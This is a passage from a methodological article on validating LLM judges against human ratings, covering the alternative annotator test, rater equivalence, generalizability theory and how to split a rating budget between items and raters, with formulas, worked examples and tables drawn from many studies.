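The original judges are old models, so He and colleagues repeated the comparison with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. None of them was consistently better than the original judges. Opus 4.8 agreed with the pooled label more than GPT-4 did on what a commit changed (0.54 against 0.41) but less on why (0.60 against 0.75). On readability, the three newer models scored between 0.17 and 0.19, below both Mistral Large (0.28) and the matched baseline (0.40).

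The comparison probably favours the older models somewhat. The original studies picked them as the best of several judges on these same ratings, and the newer models used the prompts that worked best for the older ones. The newer models might have done better with prompts written for them.

He and colleagues also tested two methods that combine several verdicts from one model, GPT-5.4-mini. In CodeVisionary, several agents write separate assessments and then negotiate a score. SE-Jury combines the results of different judging strategies. The only overall results level with the matched baseline came from these methods. On conciseness, CodeVisionary matched people, scoring 0.53 to their 0.56 for Java and 0.55 to their 0.54 for Python. On readability, CodeVisionary scored 0.52 and SE-Jury 0.46, both above the human 0.40, but neither difference was significant. CodeVisionary's lead on readability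 became significant in a stricter check that scored the judge and the held-out rater against the same eight people.

Each method did poorly on at least one criterion. CodeVisionary scored 0.02 on the fluency of Java summaries, compared with 0.52 for a held-out human, and SE-Jury scored below zero on conciseness in both languages.

The readability result is also weaker than it looks, as another of He and colleagues' measures shows. Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA) compares the judge with individual ratings and gives more weight to items on which people agree. For each item i, let Hᵢ be the average distance between two raters' scores, Jᵢ the judge's average distance from the raters, and Rᵢ the expected distance for a random scorer that uses each score as often as the raters do overall. Then

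HCA = Σ wᵢ(Rᵢ − Jᵢ) / Σ wᵢ(Rᵢ − Hᵢ), with wᵢ = max(0, Rᵢ − Hᵢ)

The score is 0 for a random scorer and 1 for a judge as close to the raters as they are to each other. Items on which people agree no better than chance get no weight. On readability, CodeVisionary scored 1.13, but GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.99 by itself and even the small model Mistral 7B scored 0.61. The students disagreed so much that random scores were almost as close to their ratings as their ratings were to each other, which makes it hard to tell good judges from bad ones.

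### When the judge really is closer to the average

A judge can also agree with people more than they agree with each other even when the human baseline is fair. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) measured whether chatbots support people's control over their own lives, for instance by correcting misinformation or leaving important decisions to the user. The judge, OpenAI's o3, started each response at ten points and deducted points for faults listed in a rubric. In a preregistered study, 468 crowdworkers rated 900 of the responses, with an average of 5.2 ratings per response.

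The judge's alpha with the mean human score was 0.583, while the average alpha between one worker and the mean of the other workers was 0.320. This comparison is nearly matched because both figures use a pooled label. The judge is compared with a mean that includes one more rating, but that advantage is small. If alpha behaves roughly like a correlation, the workers' figure implies a ρ₁ of about 0.20, and one more rating in the mean would raise their alpha only to about 0.34.

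So o3 predicted the average opinion of these workers much better than a typical worker did. If researchers want that average, this is a good reason to use o3 rather than hire one more worker from the same pool. But Sturgeon and colleagues write that crowdworkers are not a source of ground truth on how assistants behave, and suggest that the workers may have lacked knowledge of the subject or spent too little time on each response. If so, o3's closeness to their average is weak evidence that it applies the rubric correctly.

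Sturgeon and colleagues also inspected cases where o3 and the workers disagreed, and tended to side with o3. This supports the judge more directly, but they had designed the benchmark themselves. They recommend future studies with specialists, such as teachers for the part of the benchmark about learning.

A judge can be closer to the average simply because it is less noisy. One person's rating reflects that person's mood, strictness and attention, whereas a judge usually applies similar standards throughout. T also includes any error that the whole pool shares, so a judge that makes the same error is counted as correct. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* in which 90% of the human labels are correct. A judge that is always right agrees with 90% of the labels, but so does a judge that copies every human mistake and makes as many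 of its own, even though it is right only 80% of the time.

### The alternative annotator test

Even with a matched baseline, researchers need a rule for deciding whether a judge is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test of whether a model can replace a human rater:

1. At least three people rate a random sample of items. Calderon and colleagues find that 50 to 100 items are usually enough.
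2. The researchers leave out one rater. For each item, they compute how well the judge matches the remaining raters and how well the left-out rater does. With categories, this is the share of the remaining raters who chose the same label. With numerical scores, it is the root mean squared difference, where smaller is better.
3. The judge wins an item if it matches the others at least as well as the left-out rater does. The rater wins if the reverse holds, so both win a tie. Let a_J and a_H be the shares of items won by the judge and by the human.
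4. A paired t-test checks whether a_J is significantly greater than a_H − ε. The tolerance ε is how far the judge may fall behind and still be acceptable, given that it is cheaper and faster.
5. The researchers repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several related tests. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of the raters.

A judge can pass this test even if it does worse than the human raters. Suppose the judge and a left-out rater tie on 68 of 100 items, the rater is better on 20 and the judge is better on 12. Ties count for both, so a_H is 0.88 and a_J is 0.80, which puts the judge 0.08 behind. With ε set to 0.2, the t-test gives p ≈ 0.02, and the judge passes if the other raters' results are similar. With ε set to 0.1, p is about 0.36 and the judge fails.

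Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers, because replacing an expert saves more money. These values allow the judge to fall furthest behind the people whose ratings are most trustworthy. In their experiments with ten datasets, almost every model passed on almost every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and almost none did when it was below 0.05. Researchers who choose ε after seeing the results could often get the answer they want.

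With the suggested tolerances and the best prompting method, at least one of six models passed on nine of the ten datasets. None passed on MT-Bench, the source of the claim that judges agree with people as well as people agree with each other. That part of the test had only 120 comparisons and three raters, so the failure may reflect a lack of data.

*Judge's Verdict* (2025) also allowed a tolerance when it used z-scores to decide which of 54 models were "human-like". A model with a κ of 0.753 qualified, although the average κ between human raters was 0.801.

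The result of the alternative annotator test also depends on who the raters are. Calderon and colleagues warn that a team could choose weak raters so that its judge passes. In their simulations, a judge that was much less noisy than the raters passed even with ε at zero. They ask researchers to describe the raters, report how well the raters agreed with one another, and use a smaller ε and more items when agreement is low.

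Using good raters does not remove this dependence. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge under their test always returns the panel's majority vote, or its mean for numerical scores, so a judge that corrected the panel's mistakes would score worse. If the left-out rater voted with the majority, the majority-vote judge ties with that rater. If the rater disagreed with the majority, the remaining raters still favor the majority's label, so the judge does at least as well.

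A judge can also pass without telling items apart. In SummEval, a dataset of rated summaries, experts gave 89% of summaries a 5, the top score, for factual consistency. A judge that gave every summary a 5 would pass because it would tie with the raters on most items. Mistral-v3 also gave mostly top scores. It had the best average win rate of the six models on this dataset, although its correlation with the human scores was only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight to counter this.

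The test needs each person to rate a fair number of items. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 people rate ten pairs each, which was too few to test each rater separately, so it reported only how often the judge matched the group at least as well as the left-out person did. *AltRA-Test* (2026) avoids testing individual raters. It repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the judge's, and tests whether agreement among the three stays within an acceptable margin of the all-human figure.

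### How many raters a judge is worth

A pass or fail result doesn't show how good the judge is. Resnick and colleagues instead calculate how many human raters it would take to match the judge. They first called this measure survey equivalence and now call it rater equivalence.

They set some ratings aside and, from the rest, draw simulated panels of one, two, three or more raters per item. They combine each panel's ratings into a prediction, then score the panels' predictions and the judge's against the set-aside ratings. The power curve plots the panels' average score against panel size, and the judge's rater equivalence is the panel size at which the curve reaches the judge's score. In one of their examples the rater equivalence is 1.96, so the judge predicts the set-aside ratings better than one rater and almost as well as two.

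A poor method of combining ratings weakens the panels and makes the judge look better. Resnick and colleagues use a panel's ratings to estimate the probability that the next rater will give each label. They prove that this method is the best possible when predictions are scored by cross-entropy, which measures how much probability a prediction gave to the label the rater actually gave.

For correlations, the attenuation formulas give the answer directly. A panel of k raters is as good as the judge when √ρₖ equals r, so

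k = r²(1 − ρ₁) / (ρ₁(1 − r²))

The judge in the first example, with an r of 0.5 and a ρ₁ of 0.3, is worth 0.8 of a rater. For *HumanAgencyBench*, if we again treat alpha as a correlation, r is about 0.78 and o3 is worth about six crowdworkers.

Resnick and colleagues also advise against scoring a judge by majority votes when people can legitimately disagree. Suppose two thirds of the comments on a website are each acceptable to 55% of people, and the rest are each acceptable to 10%. A judge that always answers "acceptable" agrees with 40% of individual opinions, while one that always answers "unacceptable" agrees with 60%. But the first judge matches the majority of a large panel on two thirds of the comments and the second on one third, so the first appears better. Scoring each judge against one rater at a time and averaging the results avoids this reversal.

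If researchers can find out the correct answer, such as a biopsy result for a suspected tumour, they should score the judge against that. If a correct answer exists but nobody can observe it, and every mistake does equal harm, no panel size guarantees the right ranking of two judges. Resnick and colleagues show that a panel of three can reverse a ranking that a single rater gets right.

Rater equivalence depends on who is on the panels and who supplies the set-aside ratings. These can be different groups, as when researchers compared panels of crowdworkers with panels of journalists and fact-checkers, scoring both against experts. The same judge could be equivalent to six crowdworkers when crowdworkers supply the set-aside ratings, and to fewer or more when specialists do. The basic model also treats every rating of an item as an anonymous draw from one pool, so it cannot show whether raters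 differ in strictness, belong to groups with different standards, or change their minds from one day to the next.

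## Separating the sources of disagreement with generalizability theory

Generalizability theory splits the single error term of the earlier formulas into separate parts, such as raters' strictness, differences between groups and changes from day to day, and estimates how much each contributes. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues published the first comprehensive account of it in 1972, and researchers in language testing have used it widely since.

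Before calculating anything, the researcher has to decide which other raters, groups and occasions a score should generalize to. Suppose three nurses rate a chatbot's advice. Their average could represent the views of those three nurses, of nurses in general, or of everyone who works in a hospital. The same ratings may be a reliable measure of the three nurses' views but an unreliable measure of all hospital workers' views.

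### Choosing the admissible raters

The object of measurement is what researchers want the scores to distinguish. When they validate a judge, the object is usually the item. When they rank chatbots, it is the chatbot, and the choice of questions becomes another source of error. A facet is a condition of measurement that can vary, such as the rater, the rater's group or the occasion. The universe of admissible observations contains every combination of conditions that the researcher would accept. An item's universe score is its average score over all the conditions to which the researcher wants to generalize, and it replaces T in the earlier formulas.

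In generalizability theory, the investigator chooses the conditions, as Brennan (1992) explains in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*. One writing researcher might accept any college instructor with a doctorate in English as a rater, while another might want high school teachers. The first researcher's results can be sound and still be of little interest to the second.

With AI judges, the choice of admissible raters determines whose judgments count. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026), six senior diabetes specialists rated answers to patients' questions about diabetes and glucose readings, including how clear each answer would be to a layperson. The study can show how reliable the specialists' clarity ratings are if specialists are the admissible raters. But if the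 admissible raters are patients, the study has no admissible clarity ratings, and adding more specialists would not provide any.

Excluding raters also changes the universe. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) removed 31 raters from a study of whether chatbot conversations were safe. They flagged raters who disagreed with the others unusually often, repeated the same answer, or took an unusual amount of time, and then checked their answers by hand. Many of the 31 were probably careless. But a filter on disagreement can also catch attentive people with uncommon views, and removing them makes the remaining ratings look more reliable.

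The researcher must also decide whether each facet is random or fixed. A facet is random if the conditions in the study stand for a larger set, as when three crowdworkers represent all the workers on a platform. It is fixed if every repetition would use the same conditions, as when a hospital wants to know only what the three members of its review board think. Brennan points out that at least one facet has to be random, because otherwise the measurement would by definition have no error.

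The analysis then has two stages. A G-study (G for "generalizability") estimates how much each facet contributes to the variation in the ratings. A D-study (D for "decision") uses those estimates to predict how reliable other designs would be, such as one with more raters or raters from more groups.

### When every rater scores every item

In the simplest design, the same raters score all the items. The score that rater r gives item i is then

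X_ir = μ + ν_i + ν_r + ν_ir,e

Here μ is the overall mean, ν_i is how far the item's universe score lies from that mean, and ν_r is how generous or strict the rater is. The last term, ν_ir,e, combines the rater's particular reaction to the item with all remaining noise. If each person rates an item only once, researchers can't tell a lasting dislike of that item from a momentary lapse. They can separate the two by asking some raters to score the same items again on another day.

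Each term has its own variance: σ²_i for items, σ²_r for raters and σ²_ir,e for the remainder. Which of them count as error depends on the use of the scores. A relative decision depends only on how the items rank. A strict rater who scores everything a point lower leaves the ranking unchanged, so σ²_r drops out. With k raters, the generalizability coefficient is

Eρ² = σ²_i / (σ²_i + σ²_ir,e/k)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula again, for the case in which raters are the only facet. An absolute decision depends on the level of the score, for example whether an answer reaches 4 out of 5. A different set of raters could then change the result merely by being stricter, so the dependability coefficient counts both sources of error:

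Φ = σ²_i / (σ²_i + (σ²_r + σ²_ir,e)/k)

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, illustrates the method with simulated data, so the numbers describe no real raters. In the simulation, 120 learners of English write to a professor to ask for more time, and three human raters score every request from 0 to 5. The G-study gives variances of 0.871 for the requests, 0.145 for the raters' strictness and 0.391 for the remainder. For one rater, Eρ² is 0.871 / (0.871 + 0.391) = 0.69. The same variances give the other values:

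| Raters per item | Eρ² (ranking items) | Φ (score levels) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

A judge's correlation with the human labels concerns ranking, so Eρ² is the relevant coefficient. If the judge has to apply a pass mark as people would, Φ is more appropriate.

In crowdsourced datasets, raters often don't all rate every item. If each item has its own three raters, one item may get three strict people and another three lenient ones, which changes the ranking. Differences in strictness then count as error even for relative decisions, and in Kishore's example the reliability of the ranking with three raters would be 0.83 instead of 0.87. Researchers also can't tell from such data how much of the error comes from strictness. Brennan therefore recommends that the pilot (the G-study) use a crossed design, in which every rater scores every item, even if the main data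 collection will not. A crossed pilot, unlike one with separate raters for each item, can be used to predict the reliability of both designs.

### Raters from different groups

Suppose that raters belong to groups, such as nurses and patients, whose views of particular items differ. The model then needs a term for the item × group interaction, which is large when one group likes some items more than another group does. Each rater belongs to one group, so raters are "nested" in groups. If a study has G groups with n raters in each, and all of them rate every item, then

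Eρ² = σ²_i / (σ²_i + σ²_ig/G + σ²_ir:g/(Gn))

The three variances come from items, the item × group interaction, and differences between raters within a group combined with noise. In a hypothetical example, suppose they are 0.50, 0.15 and 0.60.

Ten raters from one group reduce the last term to 0.60/10 = 0.06. If only that group's opinion matters, the group is a fixed facet and its particular views are part of what the researcher wants to measure. The reliability is then (0.50 + 0.15) / (0.50 + 0.15 + 0.06) = 0.92. If the labels should hold for all groups, those views are error, and the same ratings have a reliability of only 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.15 + 0.06) = 0.70.

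| Raters | Reliability if only their group matters | Reliability if all groups matter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from one group | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Unlimited, from one group | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 5, one from each of five groups | – | 0.77 |
| 10, two from each of five groups | – | 0.85 |

Adding raters from one group cannot raise the second figure above 0.77 (0.50/0.65), because it does not reduce the interaction variance. Five raters, each from a different group, give the same figure as an unlimited number from one group. As Brennan notes, the Spearman-Brown formula does not apply when generalizing over more than one facet. It would predict that going from ten raters to twenty within one group raises the figure from 0.70 to 0.83, but the figure would rise only to 0.74.

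A team that recruited from a single group would not detect this problem, because a second panel from the same group would give nearly the same labels. With only one group, the team cannot separate item variance from item × group variance. Brennan calls this "the problem of one" in *Confounded Effects* and writes that researchers often neglect it or fail to notice it. An AI judge that perfectly reproduced this group's average opinion would look flawless in the validation, yet correlate at only 0.88 with the average opinion across all groups.

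These calculations treat the groups as a random sample from a large number of possible groups, but sometimes the target population consists of a short, known list of groups. If it consisted of exactly the five groups in the table, in equal shares, the groups would be a fixed facet with none missing, and ten raters would give a reliability of 0.90. The size of the item × group variance depends on the task and the groups, and only a study that recruits from at least two groups can estimate it.

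### Agreement on one task and reliability across tasks

Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, show how much these choices matter with real ratings. They used writing tasks from the AP Chinese exam, which American students take for college credit. Thirty college students each wrote two stories and two emails. Two trained exam raters and seven AI models scored all 120 texts from 0 to 6. Here the student is the object of measurement, and the tasks and raters are facets.

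For scores averaged over two stories and two emails with two raters, the generalizability coefficient (Eρ²) was 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI raters. The human raters differed more in average strictness, but that does not affect how students are ranked. The AI raters disagreed more about which students wrote better. For the stories, the residual variance was 0.311 for AI raters and 0.068 for human raters.

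However, the two figures describe different kinds of rater pool. Both people marked for the official exam, while the models ranged from ChatGPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and so differed widely in ability. We should expect 0.71 from two models drawn at random from such a mixture. The best of the seven might do better, and so might newer models.

Raters this different are not interchangeable, so adding one can make the average less reliable. For the email tasks, averaging one human and two AI raters gave a less reliable score than averaging one human and one AI rater, because the second AI rater raised the AI share of the score from one half to two thirds.

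Song and colleagues also compared the reliability of one human rater's scores in two cases. In the first, every repetition would use the same task, so the task is fixed. This corresponds to the ordinary correlation between two raters. In the second, any similar task would be acceptable, so the task is random:

| | Story | Email |
|---|---|---|
| Same task each time | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Any similar task | 0.57 | 0.54 |

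Raters agreed more about the emails than about the stories. But the students' ranking changed more from one email to the next, so a single email was no better a guide to a student's writing ability than a single story. Similarly, raters may agree strongly about which chatbot answered one question better, even though the other would have answered a different question better.

### The judge's own facets

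Researchers can apply the same method to the judge, whose scores may change with the model, the wording of the prompt and the run. In Kishore's simulation, three models score every request with four versions of the prompt, five times each. When one model repeats its scoring with one prompt, Krippendorff's alpha between the runs is about 0.93. But if other models and wordings are equally acceptable, Eρ² for a single score is only 0.74. Averaging five runs of the same judge raises it to 0.78, while averaging one run from each of the three models raises it to 0.87.

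Whether models should count as random depends on the claim. With four prompts and three models, Eρ² is 0.93 if the claim is about language models in general and 0.98 if it is about only these three. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats the judge model as fixed because researchers usually pick one on purpose.

The choice of judge can matter a great deal. Messing had three models judge 141 chatbot responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges' average verdicts accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the benchmark's overall score, and disagreements over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. If one of these judges had passed a validation against people, that would be weak evidence about the other two.

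### Human ratings of AI output

The diabetes study shows how unreliable expert ratings of AI output can be. Guo and colleagues collected 144 answers from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 and 144 from clinicians. Three of the six specialists rated each answer from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written it. The researchers reported intraclass correlations for random raters and absolute agreement, which amount to Φ when raters are the only facet:

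| | One specialist | Three specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Overall quality | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Clinical accuracy | 0.09 | 0.22 |

The lowest values are for clinical accuracy, the quality for which specialists seem most necessary. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take 42 specialists by the Spearman-Brown formula. That number is very uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for one specialist's reliability runs from 0.007 to 0.159, which corresponds to a range from more than 560 specialists down to 22.

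Like kappa, these coefficients also fall when the items are similar, so a low value does not necessarily mean the raters made large errors. The chatbot's answers averaged 4.4 out of 5 for accuracy, which left little room for them to differ. Huang and colleagues' study of emotional-support conversations is a clearer example. Their generalizability coefficient for safety calibration was 0.60, the only one below 0.80, which they attribute to nearly all the models scoring close to the maximum rather than to disagreement among the raters. Brennan advises in *Coefficients and Indices in G Theory* that researchers almost always need to report the error variances as well. Readers could then tell whether a low coefficient came from large rater errors or from items that were too alike.

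The diabetes coefficients also depend on which answers the researchers pool. For overall quality, a single specialist's rating had a reliability of 0.27 across all 288 answers, but 0.15 among the chatbot's answers and 0.05 among the clinicians'. The estimates are too imprecise to show that the last two differ, but part of the 0.27 probably comes from the gap between the two sources, since the chatbot's answers averaged 4.37 and the clinicians' 3.58. A judge could therefore correlate fairly well with these labels just by recognizing the chatbot's style. To find out whether it can tell a good chatbot answer from a poor one, researchers would have to validate it on the chatbot's answers alone, where the labels are much less reliable.

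Homan and colleagues had far more raters, with 252 people in the United States and India judging 1,340 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each conversation had 60 to 104 raters. Each rater answered a list of safety questions, and the researchers reduced the answers to one verdict of safe, unsure or unsafe. They then fitted a multilevel model with a separate effect for each conversation and each rater.

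The model places each verdict on a continuous scale of perceived danger, with one threshold between "safe" and "unsure" and another between "unsure" and "unsafe". The standard deviation was about 0.89 between conversations and 0.85 between raters, with the standard deviation of the remaining noise fixed at 1. Verdicts therefore depended almost as much on the rater's strictness as on the conversation. These figures imply that one rater's Eρ² is about 0.44 and Φ about 0.32. The gap matters because safety testing usually aims to decide whether a response is acceptable rather than to rank responses.

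Some of the apparent differences in strictness in these estimates may come from the phase or the country, because the researchers collected the ratings in three phases with partly different people and conversations. Using only the third phase avoids most of this problem, because all 104 of its American raters judged the same 350 conversations. Those ratings are also available as DICES-350, described in *DICES Dataset* (2023), and their crossed design makes them well suited to a G-study.

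The other weakness is that the model does not estimate a general item × group variance. Homan and colleagues describe a term that would let the effect of race or ethnicity vary across conversations, but none of the models they report includes it. The models do allow groups to respond differently to more harmful conversations, which captures one part of that variance.

Many multilevel models of human ratings are not designed to measure reliability. In *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalized language models, each participant gave 16 ratings from 0 to 100, one for each combination of four models and four domains. The analysis gives each participant a separate baseline so that generous and strict raters do not distort the comparison of language models, but it leaves each person's preferences for particular models in the error term. Measuring how much people disagree about the models would require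 adding a participant × model term.

### What the estimates cannot settle

A variance estimate is imprecise when it comes from only a few raters, groups or models. In Kishore's simulation, the estimated variance in strictness between the three AI models is 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The estimate for the three human raters is similarly imprecise. Small samples can even produce negative estimates, though a variance cannot be negative. Song and colleagues, who had only two human raters, replaced their negative estimate with zero. Kishore suggests reporting the intervals and using more levels of a facet where possible. If that is too expensive, researchers can treat the facet as fixed and limit their conclusions to the raters, groups or models they studied.

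*Identifying Sources of Disagreement* (Bayerl and Paul, 2007) uses generalizability theory to reanalyse a study in which four teams transcribed speech sounds, either in broad outline or in fine detail. Differences between the teams accounted for 0.4% of the variance in agreement, and the level of detail for 34%. Training the teams to be more alike would therefore have achieved little, while broader transcription would have helped, since agreement averaged 89% for broad transcripts and 64% for detailed ones. But the 34% is a very rough estimate because the study had only two levels of detail, so it better supports a comparison of these two ways of transcribing than a general claim about detail.

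The formulas for Eρ² and Φ also assume that the scale's steps are equal, so that moving from 1 to 2 means as much as moving from 4 to 5. This is doubtful for yes-or-no labels and for short scales, especially when many ratings are at the top or bottom. Models with thresholds, such as the one Homan and colleagues used, suit these data better, though their coefficients describe the underlying scale and not the average of the original ratings. The choice of model does not always change the conclusion. When Messing analysed right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, differences between questions were by far the largest component in both an ordinary model and one designed for binary data.

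Finally, a high coefficient does not establish validity, because any error that all admissible raters share becomes part of the universe score. Kishore built such an error into the simulation by making every AI model reward longer requests. The AI scores averaged over four prompts and three models still had an Eρ² of 0.93, correlated at 0.88 with the mean human scores, and were almost exactly as generous as the human scores, so the bias could not be detected from these figures.

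Kishore detected length bias by checking whether the gap between the AI and human scores grew with length. For each additional 9.5 words (one standard deviation), the AI score rose by 0.23 points relative to the human score. But this check uses the human ratings as the standard, so it would miss any undeserved reward for length that people and models both give.

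## Whether to buy more items or more raters per item

A team that can afford 1,000 ratings could collect one rating for each of 1,000 responses, or have ten people rate each of 100. Researchers who have compared such designs give opposite recommendations, largely because they were estimating different quantities.

### What each choice reduces

Suppose a team wants the average rating of a chatbot's responses. It samples N items, collects K ratings of each, and divides the work equally among R people. With the variance components from generalizability theory, the variance of the average is

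Var = σ²_i/N + σ²_r/R + σ²_e/(NK)

Here σ²_i is the variation between items, σ²_r is the variation in raters' strictness, and σ²_e is everything else. The budget fixes the total number of ratings, NK, and therefore the last term. Adding items shrinks the first term, and adding raters shrinks the second. Extra ratings of the same item shrink neither unless they bring in new raters, so the best design for estimating an average is to collect one rating per item and spread the items across as many raters as possible.

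R, the number of raters, is easy to confuse with K, the number of ratings per item. If 100 people each rate a separate set of ten items, 1,000 items get one rating each, so R is 100 and K is 1. If they all rate the same ten items, R is still 100, but K is now 100 as well.

The reliability of the individual labels changes in the opposite direction. If σ²_i is 0.3, σ²_e is 0.7 and all raters are equally strict, 1,000 ratings give:

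| Design | Standard error of the average | Reliability of each item's label |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, 1 rating each | 0.032 | 0.30 |
| 200 items, 5 ratings each | 0.047 | 0.68 |
| 100 items, 10 ratings each | 0.061 | 0.81 |

The formula also covers comparisons between two systems. σ²_i then measures how much the difference between the systems varies from item to item, and raters' strictness mostly cancels out if the same person scores both systems.

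More ratings per item make sense when items are expensive. If one item costs as much as c ratings, the variance for a given budget is lowest with K = √(cσ²_e/σ²_i) ratings per item. With the variances in the table and c = 4, K is about three. A transcript of a real medical consultation might cost as much as four ratings, though a chatbot's response costs almost nothing.

### Evidence for single ratings

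In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) tested the choice between more items and more raters per item on real ratings of machine translation. They used 181 documents, translated into German by 15 systems and into Chinese by 13. Professional translators marked the errors in each translation, and a fixed scheme converted the errors into scores. For each document, three of these translators rated every system's version, drawn from a pool of seven for German and six for Chinese.

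The researchers simulated smaller studies by drawing from these ratings and checked how often one study confirmed another. A second study confirmed the first if every significant difference between two systems in the first pointed the same way in the second. Studies with one rating per document were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings each on half as many documents.

The raters' agreement helps explain this. When two raters of the Chinese translations ranked the systems on a single document, their rankings correlated at only 0.29 on average (Kendall's tau). Across the roughly 90 documents they shared, the correlation was 0.85, as much of their disagreement about particular documents cancelled out.

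Having one rater score all the systems' versions of a document, rather than splitting them among raters, roughly doubled stability for German. But the raters were trained professionals, and no item had more than three ratings, so the result may not carry over to crowdworkers.

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, proved a similar result for classifiers that give yes-or-no verdicts. It applies directly to choosing between two AI judges that label responses as safe or unsafe. The correct label is the one most people in the rater population would give, and each rater gives it with probability q above 0.5. With a large enough budget, one label per item gives the best chance of identifying the more accurate judge.

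A simplified version of the argument compares one label per item with a majority vote of three. The vote makes labels more accurate, which widens the expected gap between the two judges' scores by a factor of 1 + 2q(1 − q), where q is the probability that a single label is correct. This factor is at most 1.5. Spreading the same number of labels over three times as many items gives a larger gain, because it reduces the noise by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. The proof covers only large budgets, but Dorner and Hardt also checked nearly five billion combinations of settings for smaller ones, and single labels were consistently best.

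The theorem assumes that labelling errors don't favour the worse judge. This assumption can fail if, for example, some raters pass summaries that are only mostly correct and the worse judge is lenient in the same way. Pooling several raters' labels for each summary then helps, provided most raters label such summaries correctly.

Using one label per item gives a poor estimate of a judge's accuracy. If a judge is right on 90% of items, 80% of the labels are right, and their errors are independent, the judge will match only 74% of the labels. The labels may still show which of two judges is more accurate.

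### Why simulations favour many raters

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* They fitted simulations to seven datasets of human ratings, including toxicity ratings of online comments. Model A drew its responses from the same distribution as the human raters, and model B from a slightly distorted one. The raters and both models each gave K responses per item, and the researchers used a statistical test to check whether A's responses were closer to the raters' than B's.

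For a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item could make the test more sensitive. With 1,000 items, it took at least 25 raters per item to reach statistical significance on mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mean response and the human mean.

That metric is part of the explanation. Suppose ratings of each item are normally distributed around their average with a standard deviation of 1 point. Judge A always gives the average, while judge B misses it by 0.3 points, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Measured against one rater, A is off by 0.80 points on average and B by 0.83, because the rater's own deviation hides most of the difference between the judges. Measured against the mean of 25 raters, A is off by 0.16 and B by 0.31.

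With 2,500 ratings and error measured as absolute distance, the gap between the judges is about 6.2 standard errors if 2,500 items have one rating each, and 7.6 if 100 items have 25 each. With squared errors, both designs would give 7.5, and the design with more items would give the larger gap if B's errors varied in size. A preference for more raters per item can therefore come from using absolute distances.

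Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, compared metrics on data with unordered categories. Their accuracy metric is the share of items on which a model's most common answer matches the raters' most common answer. Total variation compares the full distributions, by adding up the differences between the model's and the raters' shares for each category. The table gives the smallest budget that reached significance, and the number of ratings per item that worked best at that budget:

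| Dataset | Accuracy: budget | Accuracy: ratings per item | Total variation: budget | Total variation: ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety (DICES-350) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive comments, 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, 5 categories | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, 12 categories | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

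Accuracy usually favours single ratings. The exception has 12 categories, so a few raters probably often miss the most common answer.

Total variation favours extreme designs. A budget of 500 with 80 ratings per item covers six conversations, and a budget of 250 with 240 ratings per item covers a single tweet. Such small samples can work in the simulation because B is a distorted copy of A, so it is worse on practically every item. Real systems have different strengths, so either one could look better on six conversations. In the formula's terms, σ²_i is small in the simulations, but the translation results suggest it is substantial for real systems.

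Even in the simulation, using many raters per item is not clearly better. With 2,500 ratings modelled on the toxic comments, model A did better on total variation in 86% of runs with one rating per item, 77% with 25, and 87% with 250. It did better on accuracy in 86%, 56% and 23% of runs, respectively.

Researchers need many ratings per item to measure how opinion on each item is distributed. If half of all people would call a response unsafe, the share who do so in a sample of five raters has a standard error of 22 percentage points, compared with 5 points in a sample of 100. Ratings of other items can't make up for too few ratings of this one. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) accordingly recommend more items for matching a majority vote and more raters per item, often over ten, for capturing the range of opinion.

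### When the same people rate many items

Both sets of simulations treated each response as coming from an anonymous person, which leaves out the strictness term σ²_r/R. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) included this term in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by resampling real ratings from identifiable raters. Every rater in DICES-350 judged every conversation, so the researchers could compare drawing new raters for each conversation with keeping the same raters throughout, so that a strict rater stayed strict on every conversation.

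Using the same raters for every conversation made differences between the models harder to detect. With 5,000 ratings, 40 per conversation, the p-value for accuracy was 0.019 when each conversation had new raters and 0.045 when the raters stayed the same. When the difference between the models was smaller, accuracy reached significance at 25,000 ratings with new raters, but did not reach it even at 50,000 with the same raters.

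In the toxicity dataset, the same people had rated all 20 comments in a batch. When the researchers preserved these batches, the smallest sufficient budget rose from 500 to 2,500 ratings for accuracy and from 500 to 1,000 for mean absolute error.

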